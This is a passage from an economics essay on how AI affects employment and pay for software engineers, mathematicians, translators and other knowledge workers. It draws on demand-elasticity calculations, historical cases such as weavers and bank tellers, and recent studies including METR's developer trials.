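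By this reasoning, writing well-specified code and proving well-specified theorems are only weakly tied to the rest of each job. Engineers are more exposed to having their jobs split than university mathematicians are, because a company saves money directly by splitting them. Radiologists are the best protected for now.

### Where economists disagree about software

Garicano classes writing a function in a well-specified program as work that AI can take over entirely, but he told Mounk in early 2026 that he saw no big drop in the employment of programmers. Both can be true if most programmers do much more than write such functions. A news report carried by longform.social (2026) concluded from Garicano and colleagues' paper that software engineers in particular should be worried, but his own examples suggest a narrower risk.

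Smith wrote that engineers had become "mainly checkers and maintainers" of code that AI writes. Two engineers objected in the comments. One said that an engineer's job is to define and solve problems, and that coding is "incidental" to it. The other said that AI doesn't turn engineers into checkers of code, just as nail guns didn't turn carpenters into checkers of nailed wood. Surveys of how developers spend their time, which the programmer Simon Willison discusses on his blog, also suggest that meetings and debugging limit developers more than writing code does. But the nail gun comparison is out of date, because a carpenter still has to place every nail, while a coding agent can write, run and repair a program before anyone looks at it. Agents now do much of the debugging too.

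Gans and Smith disagree more deeply about how companies will redefine the job. Gans thinks its boundaries may move quickly as firms separate oversight, client work and technical work. Smith expects companies to hire generalists instead. He argues that AI's strengths and weaknesses change too fast for employers to know which specialists they need, so they will want people who can fill whatever gaps appear, like the Japanese "salarymen" whom companies used to rotate between departments. Generalists would rely more than specialists on knowledge of their own company, so they would find it harder to change employers.

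Freelance work offers some early evidence for broader roles. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the hiring platform Upwork, sorted the work in Upwork's job postings into more than 400 standard tasks. Postings that involved AI included slightly more tasks than others and more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. However, both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. The larger budgets may reflect larger projects, and clients who mention AI may also be more ambitious to begin with.

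The same data show that some tasks are easily separated from the rest of a job. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample but only 1.3 percent of Upwork postings, and over two years its postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, web development's share of postings fell by 2 percentage points, while mobile development's rose by 2.3. AI writes code for both, so the ability to automate coding cannot by itself explain the difference.

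## Does cheaper output create enough new work?

The shift from web to mobile development on Upwork suggests that customer demand matters as well as what AI can do. All three views depend on demand. Autor and Thompson's newcomers find jobs, and the O-ring worker keeps her gains, only if customers want much more of what they produce. If AI eventually does whole jobs, extra demand helps workers only until then.

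### How much demand has to grow

Suppose AI takes over a share s of the labour in each unit of output at negligible cost, and competition makes the price follow the cost of labour. Each unit then needs 1 − s times as much labour as before, and its price falls to 1 − s times the old price. If the elasticity of demand is e, customers buy (1 − s)⁻ᵉ times as much. Multiplying labour per unit by the number of units gives

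employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − s) × (1 − s)⁻ᵉ = (1 − s)¹⁻ᵉ.

| Share of labour automated | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |

At a demand elasticity of 1, extra sales exactly replace the lost work, however much AI automates. Above 1, more automation means more jobs, so an occupation could need 90% less labour per unit and still triple in size. James Bessen derives the same threshold in *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand* (2018). He concludes that rapid technical progress need not destroy jobs, because it creates them faster when demand is elastic.

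The formula is generous to workers because it assumes that the whole price is labour and that AI is free. Let L be labour's share of the original price, and let AI cost c times as much as the labour it replaces. Then

employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − s) × (1 − L × s × (1 − c))⁻ᵉ.

The next table shows what happens when AI automates half the labour.

| | New price | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity that keeps employment level |
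|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the whole price and AI is free | 50% | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Labour is half the price and AI is free | 75% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| Labour is the whole price and AI costs half as much as the labour | 75% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| Labour is half the price and AI costs half as much as the labour | 87.5% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 5.2 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, employment grows by 41 percent in the first row but falls by 39 percent in the last. Other costs reduce the growth in output, which Albrecht calls the scale effect in *You are not a horse*, but they don't change the displacement effect. If a company keeps the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't fall, so there is no scale effect and employment falls by half.

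*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), which simulates a labour market where AI workers compete with people for positions, also suggests that an elasticity slightly above 1 is not enough. At an elasticity of 1.5, AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points, mostly because firms hired fewer people rather than because of dismissals. At elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by less than one point because firms opened enough new positions for both AI workers and people. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the pattern matches the table.

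### Why demand runs out

The formula also treats elasticity as fixed, but Bessen's history of American manufacturing shows it falling sharply. He attributes this to people having many uses for a product and valuing them differently. They buy a first set of clothes at almost any price, but curtains only when cloth is cheap. While the price is high, each cut makes many new uses affordable, but once people can afford most of the uses they care about, further cuts add little demand.

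Bessen fitted demand curves of this kind to long runs of data for three products.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the hours of work needed roughly tripled. Later, productivity grew faster than demand. Weaving mills for cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for part of the loss, especially after the mid-1990s. The elasticities are estimates from a simple model, but the model reproduces the rise and fall of employment in all three industries well.

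Even when demand grows fast, the work may go to other people. British handloom weavers prospered when machines took over spinning, because yarn became cheaper and weavers were still needed to turn it into cloth. Then machines took over weaving too, and the weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024). The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but the MIT Stone Center (2026) recounts that he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers.

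Yet many weavers kept working after power looms arrived, though they spent their time fixing mechanical problems and coordinating several looms (Freund and Mann 2025, *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*). Elastic demand for cloth kept up the number of weaving jobs, but it did not protect the pay of people whose skill was weaving by hand.

### Bank tellers and two kinds of machine

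Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived automation. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, and the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife (2015). Fortune (2026) gives the standard explanation that each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Deregulation also made it easier to open branches in those years, so cash machines were not the only cause. The number of tellers grew by only 5 percent in those 17 years, far more slowly than American employment as a whole.

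Teller employment fell after 2010, when customers began to bank by phone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects 294,500 by 2035, a further fall of 13 percent. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 percent. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports that there were 600,000 tellers in 2010, which would make the decline over 40 percent.

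People still wanted to deposit cheques and move money, but they no longer needed a branch to do it. In an essay quoted by the investment firm Marcellus, the writer David Oks argues that the cash machine automated tasks within the old way of banking, while the iPhone created a new way that made those tasks unnecessary. His conclusion that only the second kind of change really displaces workers is too strong, since automation within an industry displaced the handloom weavers. But a study of tellers in 2005 would have found elastic demand for branches and missed the technology that was about to make branches less useful.

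More demand also doesn't create work for people in an occupation when machines do the whole job. The United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, according to Conversable Economist, and the job then disappeared even though people made more calls. Bessen found this to be rare. He attributes the disappearance of only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, largely to automation. But he wrote in 2018 and expected his analysis to hold for only 10 or 20 years because AI might later replace whole occupations.

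### How much more software people write

Uploads of code changes to GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, rose by 80 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with an earlier average of 15 percent a year. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report this figure in *The Customer Is the Builder*, along with a 67 percent rise in new public projects over twelve months. In September 2026 they counted 16.5 million public changes that credited an AI tool, about 20 times as many as a year earlier.

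App launches have risen recently too. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that the number of new apps launched each year in Apple's App Store fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30 percent in 2025 to nearly 600,000. TechSpot (2026) reports almost 560,000 launches in the first half of 2026, most of them apparently of low quality.

Much of this growth never reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

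| What the developer produces | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 30% |

The employment formula's predictions depend on whether output is measured in commits or releases. If developers worked the same hours as before, each commit took 64 percent less labour and each release only 23 percent less. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula predicts a 40 percent loss of jobs based on commits and a 12 percent loss based on releases. At an elasticity of 1.5, it predicts gains of 67 and 14 percent. Customers use releases, so the estimates based on releases are the better guide. They may be too small for late 2026, because the data end early that year and leave out any effect of fully autonomous agents on releases.

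Use of new apps has not grown with their number. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that apps launched in 2025 attracted no more total use in their first three months than those launched in 2024, whether in Apple's store, Google's or the one for Chrome browser extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The researchers cannot tell whether this is because the extra apps are poor or because people have no more time to find and use them.

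Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion that cheaper production can also increase demand by allowing more variety, as when General Motors overtook Ford by selling more models and colours. There is little evidence of this in the app stores so far, where a growing share of new apps fails to find even a small audience. But free apps that compete for people's spare time are a poor guide to demand for business software, which most engineers are paid to write.

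### How much more software people buy

Businesses do not appear to have switched from buying software to building their own. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025, while in-house software fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. These are shares, so they do not show how much total spending grew. Government statisticians also value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so if the same staff built twice as much, its measured value would not change.

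Surveys give some sign that organisations are building software they would otherwise have bought. In a McKinsey survey of organisations in May and June 2026, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the function with coding agents. The survey did not measure how much money this involved. In a separate survey of developers, only 18.6 percent of those who build software in-house said they were replacing a paid product. Most wrote small scripts or tools for their own team.

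When customers build their own software, the amount of software can grow without creating work for the engineers who used to supply it. A department that records screen demonstrations, for example, needs only a few of a commercial product's functions, and its staff already know which ones. Malo and colleagues point out that the saving from building a tool must also cover the cost of checking, hosting, securing and repairing it, which favours small tools over large, regulated systems. Customers may also skip the program and ask an AI assistant to do the task, much as bank customers began to skip the branch.

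There is no reliable estimate of the elasticity of demand for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that falling costs make new applications worthwhile, but leaves open whether total demand will grow more than in proportion to the fall in costs. Total spending on software would be the best evidence, because in the simplest version of the formula all revenue goes to labour, so spending and employment change by the same factor.

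By Bessen's reasoning, demand is likely to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs with many different uses. Business software fits that description better than phone apps do, since many firms still run on spreadsheets and old systems they haven't had the money to replace. But this argument concerns potential demand, and employers' early reactions were cautious. Raymond and Dillon (2026) found in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that adopting GitHub Copilot cut firms' technical hiring by 29 percent, with no change in technical headcount after a year. That estimate already includes any extra hiring that resulted from firms deciding to build more.

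### Who pays for mathematicians

The formula assumes that customers buy more when the price falls, but mathematics largely lacks such customers. Based on the official job counts and mean salaries given earlier, American university teachers of mathematics earn about $4.4 billion a year in total, compared with about $250 billion for software developers. Universities pay their mathematics teachers from tuition, public funds, grants and endowments.

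Teaching creates many of the posts. A department that filled 6,000 course places a year in classes of 40 would run 150 classes. If each mathematician taught three, it would need 50 mathematicians.

| What changes | Classes a year | Classes per mathematician | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 3 | 50 |
| Theorems become ten times cheaper | 150 | 3 | 50 |
| The university asks for more teaching because research takes less time | 150 | 4 | about 38 |
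| AI tutors make classes of 60 workable | 100 | 3 | about 33 |
| Enrolment falls by a fifth | 120 | 3 | 40 |

Universities fund much research by giving mathematicians light teaching loads. The danger is that as theorems become cheaper to produce, administrators could decide that research needs fewer hours and raise those loads.

Research grants come closer to the formula. A funder with a fixed budget spends the same amount whatever a theorem costs, which is equivalent to an elasticity of exactly 1. Suppose a programme spends $3 million a year on 15 mathematicians at $200,000 each, and AI then does half the work in each result at half the cost of the labour it replaces. With the same budget, the programme now gets a third more results but employs 10 mathematicians instead of 15, and spends the remaining $1 million on computing.

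Endowments offer the most protection. A gift of $5 million that pays out 4 percent a year provides $200,000 annually for a professorship, even if the price of proofs falls. Etingof and Gerovitch say that endowments support a "noticeable share" of positions in mathematics but give no figure. The share is probably much higher at rich private universities, such as their own, than at public ones that depend on student numbers and state budgets.

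Etingof and Gerovitch also expect teaching posts to last. Students have had excellent textbooks and lectures online for years, yet universities still teach in person, so cost alone evidently does not decide how they teach. Mathematicians would still have to interpret AI's results and pass on mathematical culture, and new applications, including work on AI safety, could employ more of them. This is a good argument that society will need some mathematicians, but a weaker one about how many, because a smaller profession could also interpret results and keep the culture alive.

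Funders may also cut back. An agency that pays for mathematics because it is useful could buy the results from an AI company, or wait for companies to publish them for free to show off their models. An agency that values human understanding has a reason to keep paying mathematicians, but it must justify that spending over other uses of public money.

Many students take mathematics because a degree in computing or engineering requires it. If AI made those careers less attractive, mathematics departments would lose students and eventually posts, even if every funder of pure research kept paying. Universities usually shrink departments by not replacing people who retire, so mathematicians still looking for a post would be affected first.

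## What studies of other knowledge work have found

The three views predict different effects on pay and employment. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have been able to compare those predictions with what happened to accountants, lawyers, teachers and other professionals. Most found that AI changed people's tasks well before it clearly changed their pay or the number of jobs. Some of their results conflict, partly because some studies measured who used AI and others measured whose work AI could in theory do.

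### New tasks at unchanged pay in Denmark

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in Denmark about AI in late 2023 and again in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots could save a lot of time, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. Each time they invited 115,000 people and about 25,000 answered. They matched the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

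Chatbots were already common. About 43 percent of employers encouraged staff to use them, and only 6 percent banned them. Among workers whose employers did nothing, 41 percent had used a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. Among those whose employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and offered training, 93 percent had used one at work and 28 percent used one daily.

Between 8 and 18 percent of users, depending on what their employer did, had also taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots. About 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35 percent checking it for quality or compliance, and 26 percent fitting the tools into the organisation's work. Some of this work brought little benefit. Many teachers, for example, now had to detect homework written by AI, including some who had never used a chatbot.

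Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether chatbots affected pay by comparing users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users, but the gap was just as large before the release. The researchers could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent in either direction. They also found no change for people who used chatbots daily or who said they saved over an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and dismissed people at the same rates as others.

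An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), used the same two surveys and found an average time saving of only 3 percent, which helps explain the result. If employers had passed on a quarter of that saving as higher pay, earnings would have risen by 0.75 percent. The earlier version would have missed a rise of that size because it ruled out only effects larger than 1 percent. The result is therefore strong evidence against large early effects, but not against small ones. The estimates for single occupations, including software developers, are much less precise than the overall average.

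By December 2024, however, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes. Users in licensed or credentialed occupations such as teaching showed no such pattern. This fits Autor and Thompson's idea that automating expertise lets newcomers into an occupation, as long as it doesn't require a formal qualification. But the survey recorded chatbot use after many of the moves, so people may have started using chatbots because they were new to the job.

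The results only partly support the O-ring view. 85 percent of users put the time they saved into other tasks, as that view predicts, but their pay did not rise. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may have accepted easier or more interesting work instead of a raise, or may have overestimated how much chatbots helped them. The results cannot test the view that partial automation is only a stage, because the chatbots of 2024 could not do any of these jobs alone.

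### Less demand for exposed skills inside firms

Companies used other kinds of AI for years before ChatGPT, so researchers have a longer record to study. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They identified each firm's AI developers from résumés, used a language model to extract what the developers had built, and compared it with the tasks of every occupation in the firm. They could then see which tasks each firm's AI could do in a given year, whereas most exposure scores give one figure for a whole occupation.

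The first comparison was between tasks within the same occupation, firm and year. When a task's exposure to the firm's own AI was one standard deviation higher, the firm's demand for the related skills fell by 2 percent relative to its demand for other skills.

Whether an occupation shrank depended on how its exposure to automation was spread across its tasks. An automated expense system takes over one task, so staff can spend more time on their others. A basic customer service chatbot does a little of almost every task, so staff have no obvious place to move their effort. Hampole and colleagues measured each occupation's average exposure and how concentrated it was in a few tasks, then estimated how each affected the occupation's share of the firm's employment over five years.

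| One standard deviation more of | Change in the occupation's share of the firm's jobs |
|---|---|
| Average exposure across its tasks | about −14.5% |
| Concentration of exposure in a few tasks | about +7.5% |

The second row is some of the best evidence for the O-ring view's claim that people become more useful when a machine takes over a few of their tasks. It also suggests how software engineers could lose that benefit. When AI only suggested code, their exposure was concentrated in one task. As coding agents take on testing, debugging and review, engineers' average exposure rises and becomes less concentrated, and in this model both changes reduce demand for engineers.

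Growth in the firms that adopted AI offset most of the remaining loss. Fast-growing firms may simply be more likely to adopt AI, so Hampole and colleagues looked for differences in adoption unrelated to a firm's prospects. Some firms had long recruited from universities that later began to produce many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper for them to adopt. Revenue, profits and employment then grew faster at these firms. Within firms, employment in occupations near the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. But workers in these high-paid occupations tended to be at the firms that were growing, and their share of all jobs rose slightly.

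Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 percent of their share of employment over five years. Some workers whose tasks AI barely touched, such as food preparation staff, also lost share because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly. All these figures are shares, so they do not show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. The data also leave out AI that firms bought rather than built, and most firms now buy their AI.

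Evidence on firms that buy AI is weaker. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms by the financial services company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. The firms that spent most on AI, an average of $33 a month per employee, increased their headcount by 10.2 percent over the next two years. Steele and Cruz doubt that such modest spending caused so much growth. Many of these firms were probably expanding anyway.

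### Which tasks AI can do

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested Autor and Thompson's theory on data from after ChatGPT's release. They analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries and sorted occupations by whether AI could do their harder or their easier tasks. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), advertisements fell by an average of 6.1 percent in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI.

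Klein Teeselink and Carey compared jobs with the same number of tasks exposed to AI and found that pay grew more where AI could do the easy tasks than where it could do the hard ones (interview in Singh, 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*). A human resources specialist who hands over paperwork and keeps the difficult conversations is in the group whose pay grew more, and King's College London gives junior software engineers as an example of the other group. Steele and Cruz report that the gain was slight over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

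This supports the theory's prediction about pay, but its prediction about employment has less support. Autor and Thompson predict that a job will employ more people when it becomes easier. Lund and colleagues report that Klein Teeselink and Carey instead found that job losses as well as stagnant wages accompanied automation that lowered the expertise a job required, which suggests that employers need less of the work. Newcomers may still arrive later, because the historical evidence for the theory covers decades. Advertisements are also an imperfect measure of employment, since they show whom employers want to hire and what they offer, but little about the pay of people already in the job.

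The number of job advertisements fell more in countries where it is hard to dismiss staff. King's College London suggests that firms there avoid hiring people they might not need in a few years. Lund and colleagues note that a sample of 39 countries is too small to establish this.

The consultancy PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) uses the same method to estimate how common each kind of change might be. It puts about half of advertised jobs worldwide in a "democratised" group, where AI takes over much of the expert work. This group includes medical secretaries and IT systems administrators. About a quarter of jobs are "professionalised", where the work left to people takes more expertise. These figures describe what AI could do to the jobs, and PwC sells advice on the subject.

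A British study by Klein Teeselink, which used millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, seems to contradict the Danish results. According to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025), employment and wages fell most at high-paying firms and in professional occupations, while lower-paid sectors were largely unaffected. Klein Teeselink told Singh that exposed firms had also cut back on junior staff in particular.

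Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study compared firms that used chatbots with firms that did not. Klein Teeselink's British study compared firms whose work AI could do with firms whose work it could not, whether or not they had adopted it. If every accountancy firm stopped hiring because its partners expected AI to do the work soon, the British method would show a fall in hiring, but the Danish method would show no effect because users and non-users would have stopped together. Klein Teeselink thinks his result may reflect firms' uncertainty about whom they will need, rather than work that AI has already taken over.

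Humlum and Vestergaard checked for a general decline of this kind and found that the 11 occupations they studied kept a stable 20 percent share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, so any hiring freeze there must have been small or confined to certain groups. In Britain, something unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates, may also have hurt exposed firms more than others.

### Winners and losers in the same occupation

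An average effect of zero can hide large gains and losses. Freund and Mann, whose account of the handloom weavers appeared earlier, built a model to estimate how large those gains and losses might be if language models automated information processing. Their results are projections based on that assumption, not observed effects.

In the model, a worker's pay depends on how good she is at each task and how much of the job each task takes up. When a machine takes over a task, she spends the time on the others. Leaving aside changes that affect everyone in the occupation,

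change in log pay = share of time on the automated task × (skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task).

Two hypothetical lawyers each spend 40 percent of their time reviewing documents and 60 percent with clients. Their skill is on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 0.1 means about 10 percent higher productivity.

| | Skill at document review | Skill with clients | Change in log pay when AI reviews the documents | Approximate change in pay |
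|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.16 | −15% |
| Lawyer B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +0.16 | +17% |

Both lawyers have the same job title and the same exposure. A study that averaged their pay would find almost no effect.

To apply this to the whole economy, Freund and Mann had to estimate skills that nobody records. They grouped about 19,000 tasks from O*NET into 38 types and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each type. They then inferred people's skills from the jobs they chose and what they earned, using an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979. For example, someone who earns more as a software engineer than as an economist is probably better at coding than at writing.

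In their 2025 projections, average pay in the most exposed occupations rises mainly because different people do the work. Those who were best at processing information leave and earn less elsewhere, while people who are good with customers or at coordinating others stay and gain. Newcomers whose weakness at information processing had kept them out gain the most. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, adds that skill at processing information varies more from person to person than skill at routine physical work, so AI could move more people between occupations than earlier automation did.

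The projections have since become less favourable for exposed workers. The 2025 version held the prices of what each occupation produces fixed. In slides from June 2026, Freund and Mann let prices change and projected that moderate exposure raises pay on average while high exposure lowers it. The largest gains and losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Some of the losers can't avoid the loss by changing jobs, because the other jobs that would suit them rely on the same skills and lose value too. Analytical skill earns less, while social skill and skilled manual work earn more. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

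These projections combine the first two views. People lose if their main strength is automated, as in Autor and Thompson's account, and gain if they are strong at the remaining tasks, as in the O-ring account. A mathematician known for technical power would fare worse than one known for choosing good questions or explaining results, even in the same department. But in the model, skills never change, so nobody can retrain, and the only tasks automated are those that researchers thought a language model could do in 2023.

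### Time, adoption and job titles

Most of these studies cover a short period. The Danish records end in December 2024 and Hampole and colleagues' data end in 2023, before coding agents became common. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the present to the early years of office computers, when firms spent heavily on training and reorganisation long before the benefits appeared in economic statistics. The comparison is reasonable, but one could use it to explain away any finding of no effect, and it becomes less convincing the longer the effects fail to appear.

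Slow adoption also shrinks the effects that researchers can see. In the Danish survey, 18 percent of workers used chatbots daily where employers only encouraged it, compared with 7 percent where employers did nothing. If daily use cut the labour needed for a person's work by 10 percent, employment at the two kinds of workplace would differ by only about 1 percent, less than the study could detect. In a call-centre experiment that Steele and Cruz describe, AI support raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent, but the researchers knew exactly who had the tool, and it suited the task.

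Fixed job titles hide changes within jobs. Danish pay records give a marketing professional the same job title whether she writes advertisements or corrects a chatbot's drafts, and Humlum and Vestergaard learned of the new tasks only by asking. Lund and colleagues note that O*NET's editors have added, dropped and re-rated tasks in twelve updates since 2023. Researchers who still use exposure ratings from 2023 are therefore rating some jobs by tasks that have since changed.

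### Radiologists and translators

Averages across occupations can hide effects in individual ones. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better than radiologists at reading scans. By 2017 the AI model CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays at least as well as a small panel of radiologists, and many similar tools followed.

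Radiologists nevertheless did well. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4 percent more than in 2024. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, though inflation accounts for most of that rise. McKay wrote in January 2026 that radiologists were using AI to sharpen images and spot abnormalities while still talking to patients and writing reports.

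Machines took over much more of the translator's job. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, in *Lost in Translation* (2025), compared local labour markets in the United States where people took up Google Translate at different rates between 2010 and 2023. For each extra percentage point of use, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that the country had about 28,000 fewer translation jobs by 2023 than it otherwise would have. Language models then sped up the decline. Ole Teutloff and colleagues, in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), found that demand for freelance work that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below its previous trend after ChatGPT's release.

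American statistics count translators together with interpreters, who work with speech and often have to be present in a hospital or a court. The total for the category could therefore stay steady even if the number of translators fell.

| | Radiologists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the job that AI can do | Reading scans, about 30 percent of their time | Translating text, most of the job for many |
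| Can the customer use the output without an expert? | Rarely, because a doctor must sign the report | Often, if a rough translation is enough |
| Limits on entry | Medical degree, licence and a limited number of training places | Few, except for certified work |
| Effect on employment | Demand for new radiologists kept growing | Growth slowed, and freelance demand fell |

Klein Teeselink told Singh that he would be worried if he were a translator. But he also expects far more text to be translated as translation becomes cheap, with translators checking, for example, whether an advertisement would offend Hungarians. Such work exists, but most text does not need it. More translation creates work for translators only if customers want a person to check the result, and many have already decided they do not.

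The radiologists' experience supports the O-ring view, since AI took over part of their work without making them less valuable. But licensing and the limited number of training places would have protected their pay anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the remaining tasks contributed. The translators' experience is closer to the view that partial automation is only a stage. Early software gave them rough drafts to correct, and better software then made correction unnecessary for much everyday text. Many customers stopped hiring translators, whereas Autor and Thompson's theory would have predicted lower pay but more translators, as people with weaker language skills entered the occupation.

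Much of a software engineer's job, like a radiologist's, lies outside the automated task. But software engineers, like translators, have no licensing requirement to keep others out of their field. University mathematicians don't have one either, but they earn a salary, while freelance translators are paid only when someone orders a translation.

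## What has happened to software engineers

Most studies of other professions ended before coding agents became common, but the evidence on software engineers runs to November 2026. AI's effects on engineers get smaller at each step from tasks to jobs. AI now writes most of the code at some companies. It probably makes engineers faster, though nobody has reliably measured by how much, and companies have released little extra software as a result. Hiring of engineers in the United States has fallen by more than half since 2022, but the number employed has changed much less.

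### How much of the code AI writes

Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, reports that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new production code by April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. The chief executive of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, put its figure at 65 percent. Claude writes roughly 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

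Google and Anthropic sell coding tools, so they benefit commercially from high figures for AI-written code. The figures also measure how much code the AI produced, not how much direction it needed. An engineer may write none of the code herself but still spend the morning explaining a change to the agent and the afternoon correcting its work.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has published a better measure, the share of code changes that still need a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026) puts that share at about 88 percent, so AI made only about one change in eight alone, even though it wrote most of the laboratory's production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research and development but that humans remain involved.

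Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, found that 64 percent of the companies in its data now produce most of their code with AI assistance (Briefly, *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output*). Engineers usually submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before anyone merges them into the product. GitHub said in October 2026 that AI agents had a part in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier (Tech Times UK, *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?*, 2026).

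### How much faster engineers work

In the best-known trial of AI coding tools, run in early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Dubach (2026) recounts that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 on code the developers already knew well. The more lasting lesson is that engineers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

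METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

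A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10 percent on six of them and by 80 percent on the other four, reducing the total from 100 hours to 62. If she keeps those four out of the trial because she might have to do them by hand, the trial will show a saving of only 10 percent.

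METR has since tried other methods. One of its researchers took 5,305 records of seven technical staff working with Claude Code and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimates implied that Claude Code sped up the work by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR (2026) treats this as a soft upper limit and puts the true gain in productivity substantially lower.

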